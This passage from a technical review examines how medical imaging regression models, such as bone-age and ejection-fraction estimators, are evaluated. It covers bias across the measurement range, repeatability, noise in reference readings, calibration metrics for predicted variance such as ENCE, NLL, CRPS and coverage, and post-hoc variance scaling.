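For bone age, an MAE of a few months can sound more reassuring than it should. *External Validation of Deeplasia for Automated Bone Age Assessment* (Pape, Pfäffle and colleagues, 2026) compared five AI systems on 306 children. Deeplasia had the lowest MAE for girls, 0.43 years or about 5 months, but its limits of agreement were about a year either side of the average difference. In Skaf's main group, its estimates differed from the readers' average by more than 12 months for about one child in ten.

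### Errors at the ends of the range

An average error over the whole test set mostly describes the most common patients. In *Algorithmic Guardrails for Echocardiography AI*, Kabra, Al-Kindi and Balakrishnan (2026) tested two ejection fraction models, EchoNet and PanEcho, on 4,010 videos from a hospital that had supplied no training data for either. The mean absolute errors were 6.6 and 6.3 points. Both models overestimated low ejection fractions and underestimated high ones, and their errors were largest for ejection fractions below 40%.

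Kabra and colleagues followed Bland and Altman in plotting each difference against the mean of the estimate and the reference. Plotting it against the reference alone would be misleading. Some reference values are low partly because the reader made an error, so even an unbiased model would seem to overestimate them. For EchoNet, the fitted line was

estimate − reference = 18.5 − 0.33 × (mean of the two).

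When the mean is 35%, the model's estimate is about 7 points above the reference (38.5% versus 31.5%), so the patient qualifies for a defibrillator by the reference value but not by the model's. At a mean of 65%, the model's estimate is about 3 points too low. Reader error can contribute to such a slope even on this plot, but it would have to be very large to explain all of it.

Training to minimise average error encourages this pull towards common values. Suppose an unclear video could show an ejection fraction of 30% or 50%, and three-quarters of such videos in the training set had a reference value of 50%. The estimate with the lowest average squared error is 45%, which is 15 points too high for a patient at 30%. If training minimises the absolute error instead, the best estimate is the median, 50%, which is 20 points too high for that patient. In an experiment in *Imbalance in Regression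 Datasets* (2024), a network trained on very uneven data predicted almost only the most common values.

Puetz, Brandt and colleagues (2026) recommend a balanced MAE in *Exposing Blind Spots in Deep Imbalanced Regression Evaluation*. They divide the measurement range into bins of equal width, calculate the MAE in each bin and average the results, so that rare values count as much as common ones. Their data came from sensors rather than medical images. Balancing raised the error from 4.1 to 5.2 for heart rate and from 55 to 242 for one type of air pollution.

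The balanced figure is useful for ranking models, but a bin with three patients can change it a lot. A cardiologist also can't tell from it how the model performs near 35%. A table or plot of bias and spread across the range, with the number of patients in each part, would show this.

### Would a second scan give the same answer?

Doctors often care more about a change in a measurement than about a single value. *Statistical considerations for repeatability and reproducibility of quantitative imaging biomarkers* (Ye, Lim and Huang, 2022) defines repeatability as the precision of measurements made under identical conditions over a short time. Reproducibility is the precision when conditions differ, for example when the scan is done at another hospital on another machine.

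The basic measure of repeatability is the within-subject standard deviation, w, the spread of repeated measurements of one unchanged patient. Two measurements each have variance w², so their difference has variance 2w². In 95% of cases, the difference will be smaller than 1.96 × √2 × w, or 2.77w. This limit is called the repeatability coefficient, and a change in a patient that is smaller than it could easily be noise.

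Some coefficients are large. *Multiparametric magnetic resonance imaging for radiotherapy response evaluation* reports a coefficient of 65%, based on 13 patients, for an MRI measure of how fast contrast agent leaks into a tumour. The measure would have to change by about two-thirds before a doctor could be confident that the tumour had changed.

Dowsing, Menacho and colleagues (2026), in *Fully automated analysis of cardiotoxicity surveillance echocardiograms*, scanned 60 cancer patients twice within an hour, with the same operator and equipment, so the patients' hearts had presumably not changed between scans. Some cancer drugs damage the heart, and a drop of 10 points in ejection fraction can lead doctors to interrupt treatment. The two ejection fraction measurements differed by 3.6 points on average when AI software made them and by 6.6 when experts did. They differed by at least 10 points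 in 5.1% of pairs with the AI and 20.6% with the experts.

If the differences are Gaussian, these averages imply repeatability coefficients of about 9 points for the AI and 16 for the experts. Dowsing and colleagues conclude that the AI can detect a true change of more than 4.5 points. That seems too optimistic, because they double the standard deviation of one measurement, which doesn't fully account for the error in the other.

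Good repeatability does not guarantee accuracy, since a model that output 60% for every scan would be perfectly repeatable. In this study the AI was also closer than the experts to same-day MRI (5.0 points against 7.8), which is reassuring. But its ejection fractions were about 4 points higher than the experts'. In *Real-time deep learning-based image guiding and automated left ventricular measurements*, a different system gave values 2 to 6 points lower than manual ones. A patient whose hospital changed its software between two scans could therefore appear to improve or deteriorate for no medical reason.

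Many papers report repeatability as an intraclass correlation coefficient, the share of the total variance that comes from real differences between patients. Like R², it rises with the spread of the test population. If w is 4 points, the coefficient is 0.91 when the patients' true values have a standard deviation of 13 points and 0.75 when it is 7. A meta-analysis, *Reproducibility of echocardiographic measurements of left ventricular systolic function*, found only one such coefficient for AI measurements of ejection fraction. That coefficient, 0.92, is hard to interpret without knowing how much the patients differed.

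### The reference value has an error too

When a model and a reader disagree, some of the difference may be the reader's fault. If their errors are independent, the variances add:

measured error variance = model's error variance + reference's error variance.

A model with a standard deviation of 4 points, tested against a reader with a standard deviation of 3, will appear to have a standard deviation of 5. Even a perfect model would appear to have a standard deviation of 3, so no test against this reader could show that a model does better than 3. Averaging several readers helps, because the average of k independent readings has 1/k the variance of a single reading.

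Skaf and colleagues measured both kinds of error. Their main group consisted of 950 hand X-rays from children with hormonal or genetic growth disorders, and two or three people read each one by comparing it with a standard atlas. A second group of 186 X-rays, from patients with rare metabolic diseases, had five readers. Skaf's team left out each reader in turn and used the average of the others as the reference for both that reader and Deeplasia. The results for the main group, as RMSEs in months, were:

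| Reference | Deeplasia | Reader left out |
|---|---|---|
| Average of readers 2 and 3 | 9.2 | 13.8 (reader 1) |
| Average of readers 1 and 3 | 9.7 | 12.1 (reader 2) |
| Average of readers 1 and 2 | 9.1 | 13.5 (reader 3) |

Deeplasia's RMSE was lower, at 8.0 months, when measured against the average of all the available readers. The model and most of the X-rays were the same, but the reference was less noisy.

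One can estimate from the table how much of the error comes from the model. In the first row, the squared errors are 84 for Deeplasia and 190 for reader 1. Both include the same noise from readers 2 and 3, so reader 1's own error variance must be 106 higher than the model's. Solving for the variances using all three rows gives a standard deviation of about 5.4 months for Deeplasia and 9 to 12 months for the readers. The comparison with the readers therefore makes Deeplasia look considerably less accurate than it probably is.

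This calculation assumes independent errors, which is questionable here. Deeplasia was trained on readings based on the same atlas the readers used. If the atlas leads to a wrong reading of an unusual hand, the model and the readers make the same mistake and the test doesn't detect it. The 5.4 months is therefore closer to the model's distance from the average of a very large panel of similar readers than to its distance from the child's true maturity. The panel also ranged from medical students to specialists with over 30 years of experience, so beating each member is less impressive than beating a specialist.

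The same reasoning helps interpret a result described in *Reinventing the echocardiography workflow*. In 602 echocardiograms, a model disagreed less with any individual reader than three readers disagreed among themselves. If errors are independent, the difference between two equally good readers has twice one reader's error variance, while the difference between the model and a reader has the sum of their error variances. The model's error variance must therefore be smaller than a reader's, and we can conclude this without knowing the true values.

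A large error can come from the reference reading rather than the model. Deeplasia's largest error in Skaf's study was 57.6 months, for a child whose two readers had recorded 156 and 39 months. The reference was their average, 97.5, and the model's estimate was 155.1. Skaf and colleagues suspect a typing error or similar mistake by a reader. In another case, five readers gave between 108 and 156 months and the model estimated 96.6, which looks much more like a mistake by the model. Publishing the individual readings, or at least their spread, lets others tell these cases apart.

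Reader error also affects the predicted variance. A network that learns its variance from its differences from a single reader's measurements will include that reader's noise. Its intervals therefore describe where such a reader's value is likely to fall, and they will be wider than intervals for the true value need to be. If developers then test the model against the average of five careful readers, its variances may look too large even though it learned them correctly.

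## How can one test whether the predicted variance is right?

Researchers test predicted variances by comparing them with errors across many patients, because one patient's error is not enough to judge a variance. Suppose a model predicts a standard deviation of 3 points and its estimate is off by 5. The standard deviation may have been too small, but even if it was correct, about one patient in ten would have an error that large. The tests differ in how they group patients and in what they count as agreement.

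### Two definitions of calibration

Levi, Gispan and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks*, defined calibration in terms of variance. Among all the cases given a variance v, the average squared error should be v:

E[ (μ − y)² | σ² = v ] = v, for every v.

If the predicted variance is right, videos with a predicted standard deviation of 3 points should have a mean squared error of 9, and videos with a predicted standard deviation of 8 points should have a mean squared error of 64. Laves and colleagues apply the same definition to the sum of aleatoric and epistemic variance.

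*Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression* (Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon, 2018) gives an earlier definition based on quantiles. For every probability p, a share p of the reference values should lie below the predicted p-quantile, so 90% intervals should contain 90% of the reference values, 50% intervals should contain 50%, and so on.

A model can meet the variance definition and fail the quantile one. Pernot (2023), in *Validation of uncertainty quantification metrics*, simulated 5,000 cases with correct variances but errors from a Student's t distribution, which produces more very small and very large errors than a Gaussian of equal variance. For such errors, Gaussian 95% intervals contain 95% of the reference values, so a developer who checked only those intervals would not find the problem. But the 50% intervals contain about 61%, and the 99.9% intervals miss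 about 1 case in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000.

The variance definition also does not separate bias from scatter. Model A in the earlier table overestimated every ejection fraction by 8 points. If it had predicted a standard deviation of 8 points for every patient, its variance would have counted as perfectly calibrated, even though subtracting 8 from each estimate would have removed the error.

Both definitions accept a model that gives every patient the same variance, as long as that variance equals the overall mean squared error, because such a model has only one value of v to test. *Calibrated Uncertainty for Molecular Property Prediction* (2021) points out that this model scores well on both kinds of calibration, although its uncertainties are clearly not very useful. Kuleshov and colleagues also wrote that calibration alone is not enough, and they asked for sharpness as well, measured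 as the average predicted variance.

### Six measures on eight patients

Suppose a model estimates the ejection fraction from four clear videos and four poor ones. It reports a standard deviation of 2 points for each clear video and 5 for each poor one. The errors are +5, −3, −1 and −1 on the clear videos and +11, −7, −5 and +1 on the poor ones, so the mean squared errors are 9 and 49. The predicted variances, 4 and 25, are too small in both groups.

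The uncertainty calibration error (UCE), which Laves and colleagues use, sorts cases into bins by predicted variance. It averages the gap between the mean squared error (MSE) and the mean predicted variance (MV), weighting each bin by its share of the cases:

UCE = Σ (share of cases in bin) × |MSE − MV| = ½ × |9 − 4| + ½ × |49 − 25| = 14.5.

The expected normalised calibration error (ENCE), from Levi and colleagues, takes square roots first and divides by the predicted value. With B bins,

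ENCE = (1/B) Σ |√MSE − √MV| ÷ √MV = ½ × (1/2 + 2/5) = 0.45, or 45%.

The poor videos account for most of the UCE because their variances are larger. The clear videos contribute slightly more to the ENCE because their standard deviations have larger relative errors. The UCE is in squared units, here squared percentage points, so it is hard to compare between tasks.

Coverage can be calculated without bins. The 95% intervals extend 1.96 standard deviations on either side of the prediction, which is 3.9 points for clear videos and 9.8 for poor ones. The errors of 5 and 11 fall outside these intervals, so coverage is 6 out of 8, or 75%. Coverage should always be reported with the mean interval width, here 13.7 points, because widening the intervals can raise coverage.

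The standardised error, z = e ÷ σ, is the error measured in predicted standard deviations. If the variances are right and there is no bias, the variance of z is 1. Many researchers instead use the mean of z², which also increases with bias. Here the errors in each group average zero, so the two measures are equal, at 2.1. The predicted standard deviations would have to be multiplied by √2.1, or about 1.45, to bring this value to 1.

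The negative log-likelihood (NLL), introduced earlier as a training loss, also serves as a score. Its average over the test cases, again without the constant, is

NLL = ½ [ mean of z² + mean of log σ² ] = ½ (2.1 + 2.3) = 2.20.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) compares two curves. One is the predicted cumulative distribution F, which climbs gradually from 0 to 1. The other jumps from 0 to 1 at the reference value y. The score is the area under the squared difference between them:

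CRPS = ∫ ( F(t) − 1[t ≥ y] )² dt.

For a Gaussian prediction this becomes

CRPS = σ [ z (2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π ],

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve. (A preprint by Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)calibration*, prints this formula with the sign reversed.) The CRPS has the unit of the measurement, and if the predicted standard deviation shrinks to zero, it becomes the absolute error. The eight patients have an average CRPS of 3.03 points.

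The last column of the table shows what would happen if the model gave every patient the same variance of 29, the overall mean squared error.

| Measure | Ideal | Model's variances | Same variance for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 0 | 14.5 | 0 |
| ENCE | 0 | 45% | 0 |
| Coverage of 95% intervals | 95% | 75% | 87.5% |
| Mean interval width | narrow, if coverage is right | 13.7 | 21.1 |
| Mean of z² | 1 | 2.1 | 1 |
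| NLL | lower is better | 2.20 | 2.18 |
| CRPS | lower is better | 3.03 | 3.05 |

The constant variance does better on most of the measures, but a cardiologist could use only the model's own variances to decide which scans to repeat. If all the model's standard deviations were 1.45 times larger, its NLL would fall to 2.02, clearly better than the constant's 2.18. So informative variances can improve the NLL, but here they are too small overall, which cancels the benefit.

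The NLL and the CRPS are proper scoring rules, which means that a model gets the best expected score by predicting the true distribution. The NLL penalizes large errors more heavily. With a predicted standard deviation of 3, increasing the error from 6 points to 18 raises the NLL about sixfold, from 3.1 to 19.1, and the CRPS less than fourfold, from 4.4 to 16.3. *Uncertainty Quantification and Propagation in Atomistic Machine Learning* (2024) notes that critics of the NLL object to this lack of robustness. Both scores also depend on the accuracy of the estimates, so a model with worse variances can still score better if its estimates are more accurate.

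Published values of the UCE are not always comparable either. When Laves and colleagues use dropout, they average the squared errors of the individual passes instead of squaring the error of the final estimate. In the earlier example, five passes gave ejection fractions with a mean of 42% and a variance of 2. If the reference were 45%, the squared error of the estimate would be 9, but the average squared error of the passes would be 9 + 2 = 11. Laves and colleagues acknowledge that this can introduce some bias.

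### Can random uncertainties pass?

According to Levi and colleagues, the quantile definition accepts models much worse than one with a constant variance. The definition pools all the patients. Suppose every patient's error has a standard deviation of 5 points, and a coin toss sets the width of the model's 90% interval. Half the intervals extend 12.9 points either side and contain 99% of the reference values, while the other half extend 6.6 points and contain 81%. Overall coverage is 90%, although the widths are unrelated to the size of the errors.

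Levi and colleagues constructed an example that passes the test at every probability, although the predicted widths are unrelated to the individual cases. The reference values follow a standard Gaussian, and the model predicts a Cauchy distribution, which is bell-shaped with very heavy tails. For each case, the model sets the width of the Cauchy to the absolute value of a number drawn independently from another standard Gaussian. The ratio of two independent standard Gaussian numbers follows a standard Cauchy distribution, so all the predicted quantiles are right on average.

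Levi and colleagues also ran an experiment with simulated data in which the true standard deviations lay between 0.1 and 1. They drew each case's predicted standard deviation at random between 1 and 10, then applied Kuleshov and colleagues' recalibration method. This method relabels the quantiles to match the calibration set. For example, if only 80 of 100 reference values fall below the predicted 95% quantile, it becomes the 80% quantile. After recalibration, the model passed the quantile test almost perfectly, but the mismatch was obvious when they grouped the cases by predicted standard deviation.

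The objection is sound, and Laves and colleagues make it too. Measuring sharpness, as Kuleshov and colleagues advise, does not fully answer it, because random variances can have the same average as informative ones. But Levi's group criticised the test more than the recalibration method. The recalibration method reduced the ENCE for horizontal position from 16.5% to 6.0% on a task of locating objects in road scenes, while Levi's method reduced it to 8.3%. Levi's method did better on object width, with an ENCE of 8.4% against 12.6%.

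The variance definition has the opposite weakness, as Levi and colleagues acknowledge, because it detects random variances but not constant ones. They therefore also report, alongside the ENCE, the coefficient of variation of the predicted standard deviations, which is their spread divided by their mean. It is 0.46 for the eight patients and 0 for the constant variance. A high coefficient alone does not show that the predicted variances are right, since random variances can have one too.

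### Looking at the cases in groups

A reliability diagram shows the same comparison as the ENCE without reducing it to one number. For each bin, it plots the root mean squared error against the root of the mean predicted variance. The eight patients give two points, (2, 3) and (5, 7). Both lie above the diagonal, so the predicted standard deviations are too small. Points below the diagonal would mean they are too large. A constant variance gives only one point, so the diagram is not useful in that case.

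The bins matter because averages over the whole test set can hide a mismatch between variances and patients. In one simulation, Pernot shuffled a correct set of variances among the cases. The mean squared error was still 0.98 times the mean variance, close to the ideal ratio of 1. But the variance of the standardised errors was 54 instead of 1, because some cases with large errors now had very small variances. In another simulation, he replaced the variances with values scattered narrowly around their average. Both overall checks then came out close to 1, but the problem showed in the quantile test, in a plot of errors against predicted standard deviations, and in tests on groups of cases.

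Pernot calls agreement across the range of predicted variances "consistency", and agreement across the range of a feature of the case "adaptivity". A reliability diagram tests only consistency. If the eight patients all have the constant variance of 29, one cannot sort them by variance but can still sort them by image quality. The constant standard deviation of 5.4 is then too large for the clear videos, whose root mean squared error is 3, and too small for the poor ones, whose error is 7. The ENCE calculated from these two groups is 37%, not 0. In medical imaging, it would also be natural to group cases by age, scanner, or range of the estimate itself.

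### Do larger uncertainties go with larger errors?

Many papers report the correlation between the predicted standard deviation and the size of the error. This helps detect variances that carry no information, but even perfect variances can have a low correlation, because many errors are small even when the standard deviation is large. If half the patients have a true standard deviation of 3 points and half have 8, and the model predicts these exactly, the ordinary correlation is only about 0.48. With true values of 4 and 6, it is about 0.25. The correlation of 0.29 in the ejection fraction study is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much the patients' true standard deviations differed.

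Kristoffersson Lind, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Deep Regression*, advise against Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the uncertainties with the order of the errors. One reason is that even the true distribution scored only 0.03 on simulated data whose noise varied strongly. That figure looks like a miscalculation, because the correlation of the true standard deviations with the errors should be about 0.5 for the noise they describe. Spearman's correlation has limits, but this result is weak evidence against it.

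A rejection curve is easier to connect with clinical use. The developer removes the cases with the highest predicted variance, a few at a time, and plots the error on the rest. For the eight patients, removing the four poor videos lowers the root mean squared error from 5.4 points to 3.0. The error quoted earlier for the 20% of bone-age images with the smallest variances is one point on such a curve.

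The curve depends only on the order of the variances, so a model can have an excellent rejection curve and hopelessly narrow intervals.

Researchers often summarise the curve by comparing it with that of an "oracle", which removes the cases with the largest actual errors first. The area between the two curves, after both are divided by the initial error, is called the area under the sparsification error (AUSE). Even a model that predicts the variance correctly cannot normally reach an AUSE of zero. If every patient's errors are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 5, the model cannot tell in advance which patients will have large errors, so rejecting half of them leaves the error at 5, while the oracle would reduce it to 1.9. In the tests by Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues, the true distribution had an AUSE of 0.59 on data with constant noise.

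Pernot strongly recommends against using the oracle for this purpose. Instead, he repeatedly simulates errors from the predicted variances and draws the rejection curve that would result if those variances were correct. The real curve should lie close to the simulated one. Unlike the oracle, this comparison also reveals when every predicted standard deviation is too small.

### How much of a score is chance?

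The ENCE is never exactly zero in practice, even for a perfectly calibrated model, because the root mean squared error in each bin varies by chance. Pernot (2023), in *Properties of the ENCE and other MAD-based calibration metrics*, simulated perfectly calibrated data with 5,000 cases and found an ENCE of about 5% with 36 bins. For well-calibrated data, the ENCE grows with the square root of the number of bins, so ENCE values from papers that use different numbers of bins may not be comparable.

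With Gaussian errors and k cases in each bin, the ENCE to expect from chance alone is roughly 0.56 ÷ √k.

| Cases per bin | ENCE of a perfectly calibrated model |
|---|---|
| 20 | about 13% |
| 30 | about 10% |
| 100 | about 6% |
| 300 | about 3% |

A hospital that tested a model on 200 patients with ten bins should therefore expect an ENCE of about 13% even if every variance were right. Using fewer bins lowers this baseline but groups patients with very different variances. *Stratification of uncertainties recalibrated by isotonic regression* (2023) recommends at least 30 cases per bin and warns that the ENCE has no threshold below which a model can be declared calibrated.

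Pernot's remedy is to calculate the ENCE with several different numbers of bins, fit a straight line against the square root of the number of bins, and extend the line to zero. On 13,885 predictions of molecular energies, the ENCE was about 5% with 15 bins, but the line gave 1.9% at zero bins. Most of the apparent miscalibration was therefore due to chance. When the variances are badly wrong, the number of bins affects the ENCE much less.

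The result also depends on how the bins are drawn. Laves and colleagues use variance bins of equal width, which can leave very few images in the highest bins. The UCE then gives those bins little weight, although they may contain the patients who most need a second look. Levi and colleagues put equal numbers of cases in each bin, which makes the error about equally stable across bins but may group a few very uncertain cases with many moderately uncertain ones.

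Coverage varies by chance too. Its standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), so 90% intervals tested on 100 patients could easily contain 84% to 96% of the reference values. A test of that size cannot reliably distinguish a model with 85% coverage from one with 90%. With the 1,277 Stanford test videos, the range narrows to about 88% to 92%.

Rare large errors also make calibration harder to test. *Negative impact of heavy-tailed uncertainty and error distributions* (Pernot, 2024) compares two tests of average calibration on nine datasets from chemistry and materials science. One test compared the mean squared error with the mean variance, and the other checked whether the mean of z² was 1. They disagreed on five datasets, and in most of these the largest few per cent of the predicted variances strongly influenced the first test but had little effect on the second. Pernot therefore prefers the mean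 of z², though he does not consider it fully reliable.

A single case can noticeably change the mean of z², especially in a small test set. The 57.6-month bone-age error described earlier probably came from a reader's typing mistake. If the model had predicted a standard deviation of 6 months for that child, z² would have been about 92. This case alone would raise the mean of z² by 0.1 in a test set of 950 X-rays. In a set of 100, the increase would be 0.9, enough to make a perfectly calibrated model look badly overconfident.

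Pernot calculates confidence intervals by bootstrapping, or recalculating the measure many times on cases drawn at random from the test set, with repeats allowed. This helps with moderate irregularities, but in his simulations with the heaviest tails, 95% intervals included the correct value only 65% of the time. The ENCE has the same weakness, as *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025) also notes. That study is about photoplethysmography, which measures the pulse by shining light through the skin.

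One can test the predicted variance without assuming Gaussian errors, because the definition of variance and the target of 1 for the mean of z² hold for any error distribution. The Gaussian assumption is introduced when one converts a variance into an interval or uses the Gaussian formulas for the NLL or CRPS. If the mean of z² is right but coverage is wrong, the shape of the error distribution may be the cause, and rescaling the variances may not fix the coverage.

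### When the measures disagree

The most extensive comparison of these measures, by Wibbeke and colleagues, has since appeared in the *International Journal of Approximate Reasoning*. They trained ensembles of five small networks on 16 real and 10 synthetic datasets, all tables of numbers rather than images. For each dataset they calculated 13 measures, then checked whether the measures ranked the datasets in the same order.

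Most of the measures fell into two groups. The first contained the root mean squared error, sharpness, NLL, CRPS and two scores for intervals and quantiles. The second contained the calibration error of Kuleshov and colleagues, the average coverage error, a binned quantile measure and, more loosely, the ENCE. Coverage at a single level, the UCE and a combined measure of coverage and width fitted neither group well.

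The correlations between the two groups' rankings ranged from strongly positive to moderately negative, so some measures partly reversed the order that others gave. On the first real dataset, on forest fires, the model scored as highly reliable on the first group of measures and worst of all on the second. Wibbeke and colleagues found similar groups on the synthetic data, to which they had added no noise, and concluded that the disagreement comes from the measures themselves.

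But one should expect some difference between the rankings. A model that measures something inherently noisy will have a high CRPS even if every variance is exactly right, while its ENCE will be close to zero. The first group also includes the root mean squared error, which ignores the variance, so the metrics in that group seem to have agreed largely because they all reflect accuracy. The different rankings are therefore not conflicting evidence about the quality of the variances.

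In the next, more worrying experiment, Wibbeke and colleagues applied four recalibration methods to the models for the real datasets. Ignoring changes of less than 3%, they found that at least one measure improved and another got worse for nearly every combination of dataset and method. A developer could therefore present almost any recalibration as a success by choosing the measure after seeing the results.

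To find out which measures were right, they simulated perfectly calibrated predictions and then spoiled them in four ways:

- They multiplied every standard deviation by 0.9.
- They multiplied the standard deviations by factors that ran from 0.9 to 1.1 across the cases.
- They multiplied every estimate by 0.9.
- They changed the estimates and standard deviations together, in opposite directions.

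Most measures in the second group detected the uniform 10% cut in the standard deviations, while those in the first group generally did not. In the fourth test, the second group wrongly indicated an improvement on about half the datasets. The NLL detected the damage whenever the estimates had changed. The ENCE, the UCE and the combined measure of coverage and width were the most consistent. In 100 repetitions of the fourth test, all the measures did worst on the two smallest datasets, which had 164 and 206 cases.

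The 3% threshold puts the NLL and CRPS at a disadvantage, because proper scores change little when the predicted variance is slightly wrong. For Gaussian errors, cutting every standard deviation by 10% raises the expected NLL by only 0.012 and the expected CRPS by about 0.3%. The ENCE, by contrast, rises from near zero to about 11%, which is a very large relative change. A percentage change in the NLL is also hard to interpret, because changing the unit of measurement shifts the score by a constant and can make it zero.

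Some of the results counted as failures in the third test may also be correct. Most of the first group gave the estimates better scores after they were multiplied by 0.9. Suppose the true value is 10 and the estimate has no bias and a standard deviation of 5. Multiplying it by 0.9 creates a bias of −1 but reduces the standard deviation to 4.5, so the mean squared error falls from 25 to 21.25. The estimates have become more accurate, even though the reported variances no longer match their errors.

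Wibbeke and colleagues recommend the ENCE as the most practical choice, with at least 500–1,000 test cases and around 100 per bin, and advise reporting several measures. They found the combined measure, called the coverage width-based criterion (CWC), slightly more stable. It starts with the mean interval width as a fraction of the measurement's range. If coverage falls below the target, it multiplies this width by

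1 + exp( 50 × (target − coverage) ).

With a target of 95%, the multiplier is 1 at exactly 95% coverage, about 2 at 94.9%, 13 at 90% and 22,000 at 75%. The user can change the value 50, and the jump at the target makes chance differences in coverage look important. The ENCE seems better for most purposes.

Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues had instead recommended the calibration error of Kuleshov and colleagues as the most stable and interpretable of four measures. They used only two kinds of model, four synthetic datasets and one real task (measuring the shift between the two images of a stereo pair). Stability is also a doubtful advantage if the measure can be consistently wrong, as Levi showed with random uncertainties. In one of the synthetic datasets, a gap in the training data left an ensemble badly overconfident on the missing cases. Its NLL was 36, compared with −1.6 for the true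 distribution, yet its calibration error was lower than on another dataset where its NLL was only 0.8.

Wibbeke and colleagues spoiled the predictions in four ways, but never by replacing the variances with a constant, so their comparison did not test the ENCE where it is weakest. The *Good Practice Guide for quantifying uncertainties for machine learning models* (2026), written for photoplethysmography, recommends the ENCE together with coverage measures, but a suitable constant variance can pass both. The guide also suggests plotting predicted variance against error case by case. On that plot a constant variance appears as a single straight line, which shows that it contains no information about individual patients.

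## Why is the predicted variance usually too small, and does rescaling fix it?

A network learns its variance from its errors on the training images, and these are usually smaller than its errors on new patients. Suppose a bone-age network has a typical error of 6 months on its training X-rays and 12 months on new ones. Training with the negative log-likelihood (NLL) fits the variance to the squared training errors, so the network will report a variance of about 36 for new children when it should report about 144.

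Linear regression has an exact formula for this gap. If a developer fits p weights to n cases whose reference values contain noise of variance v, the expected mean squared error is

v (1 − p/n) on those cases, and v (1 + p/n) on fresh readings of the same cases.

With v = 100, n = 1,000 and p = 500, these are 50 and 150. A standard deviation learned from the training cases would be 7.1 instead of the correct 12.2. Deep networks don't follow this formula, but they usually have far more weights than training images and can fit every reference value almost exactly, including the reader's mistakes.

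The variance then collapses towards zero, as mentioned earlier. Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, show that the collapse speeds up as it goes. For one case, the derivative of the loss with respect to the variance is

∂L/∂σ² = (σ² − e²) ÷ (2σ⁴).

When the training error e reaches zero, this becomes 1 ÷ (2σ²), which grows as the variance shrinks, from 0.125 at a variance of 4 to 2 at a variance of 0.25.

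The predicted variance can be too small even when the estimates are good. In a simple example in *Reliable training and estimation of variance networks* (2019), the estimates fitted the true curve almost perfectly, but the variance was much too small. It also did not increase outside the range of the training data, where the estimates were poor.

Overfitting may not be the only reason the predicted variance is too small. In an experiment reported in *Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond* (2022), the predicted variance needed the most correction early in training, when the model still fitted badly, and less as the fit improved. Without correction, squared errors were more than ten times the predicted variance.

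### Stopping early, or restraining the network

Developers can stop training before the network memorises the training set. The training errors are then closer to the errors on new images, so the predicted variance matches those errors better. But the estimates often keep improving after the variance starts to shrink, so stopping at the best NLL on held-out cases can sacrifice some accuracy.

Jordahn and colleagues suspect that this explains part of NLL training's poor reputation. They trained several kinds of network until the estimates stopped improving on held-out data, and mostly did not see the inaccurate estimates that Seitzer and colleagues had described. The predicted variances had often shrunk almost to zero, but they often still ranked the cases correctly, and multiplying them by a constant corrected their scale.

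Another option is regularisation, which penalises large weights to discourage complicated fits. Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Pathologies of Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, studied the effect of varying the penalties on the estimate and on the variance. If the penalty on the estimate is too weak, the estimate passes through every training point and the standard deviations shrink to zero. If that penalty is slightly too strong, the estimate becomes nearly the same for every case and all remaining differences are modelled as noise. If the variance is also free to overfit, each standard deviation matches the error on its own training case.

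Both outputs fit sensibly in a region between these extremes, but its boundaries can be abrupt. Wong-Toi and colleagues reduce the search for good penalties from two dimensions to one. The search still requires training a series of models, which Jordahn and colleagues consider impractical for very large networks. Jordahn and colleagues also question whether the estimate should be restrained at all, since large networks can become more accurate on new data even after fitting the training data perfectly.

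### Multiplying every standard deviation by one number

Correcting the variance after training takes much less computation than correcting it during training. Levi and colleagues proposed multiplying every predicted standard deviation by the same factor, s, chosen to give the lowest NLL on a calibration set. *Well-Calibrated Regression Uncertainty in Medical Imaging with Deep Learning* (Laves, Ihler and colleagues, 2020) applied this method to medical images under the name σ scaling.

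For m calibration cases with standardised errors z = e ÷ σ, the NLL after scaling is

NLL(s) = ½ Σ [ z² ÷ s² + log σ² + 2 log s ].

Its derivative with respect to s is m ÷ s − (Σ z²) ÷ s³, which is zero when

s = √( Σ z² ÷ m ).

So s is the root mean square of the standardised errors, and a spreadsheet can calculate it. (Levi and colleagues print the error term with the wrong sign. Minimising their formula as printed would drive s to zero.)

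The next table applies the formula to five invented children whose bone ages a model has estimated, with all values except z² in months.

| Estimate | Reference | Error | Predicted σ | z² | Corrected σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 63 | −3 | 2 | 2.25 | 4 |
| 96 | 86 | +10 | 4 | 6.25 | 8 |
| 120 | 117 | +3 | 6 | 0.25 | 12 |
| 132 | 156 | −24 | 8 | 9 | 16 |
| 150 | 135 | +15 | 10 | 2.25 | 20 |

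The values of z² add up to 20, so their mean is 4 and s is 2. The 95% intervals contained three of the five reference values before the correction and contain all five after it. The correction does not change the estimates or the order of the children by uncertainty, so the correlation between standard deviation and size of error, the rejection curve and the coefficient of variation stay the same.

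Five cases are far too few to estimate s reliably, since leaving out the fourth child would change it to 1.66. If the errors are Gaussian and the model's variances are wrong only by a common factor, the standard error of s with m calibration cases is about s ÷ √(2m), or 4% of s with 300 cases. Rare large errors make s less stable. In a calibration set of 100 cases, the suspected typing error discussed earlier would raise s from 1 to about 1.38, making every later child's interval 38% too wide.

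On the road-scene task described earlier, Levi and colleagues needed scaling factors of only 1.1 to 1.2, and rescaling cut the calibration error for vertical position from 25.4% to 4.7%. They had frozen the rest of the network while training the variance output, and argued that this made the variance represent uncertainty on unseen data. That argument is doubtful, because the frozen network had already been trained on the same images. The small factors may be due more to the short training of the variance output, which lasted 1,000 steps of six images each.

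### The medical test by Laves and colleagues

The fullest early medical study of σ scaling is the 2021 paper by Laves and colleagues, which extended their conference paper. It used the 12,811 bone-age images and 2,579 breast-tissue images described at the start. It also used about 9,000 frames of surgical video to estimate an instrument's position, and 5,000 optical coherence tomography scans, which use light to image below a surface, to estimate a needle's position and angle.

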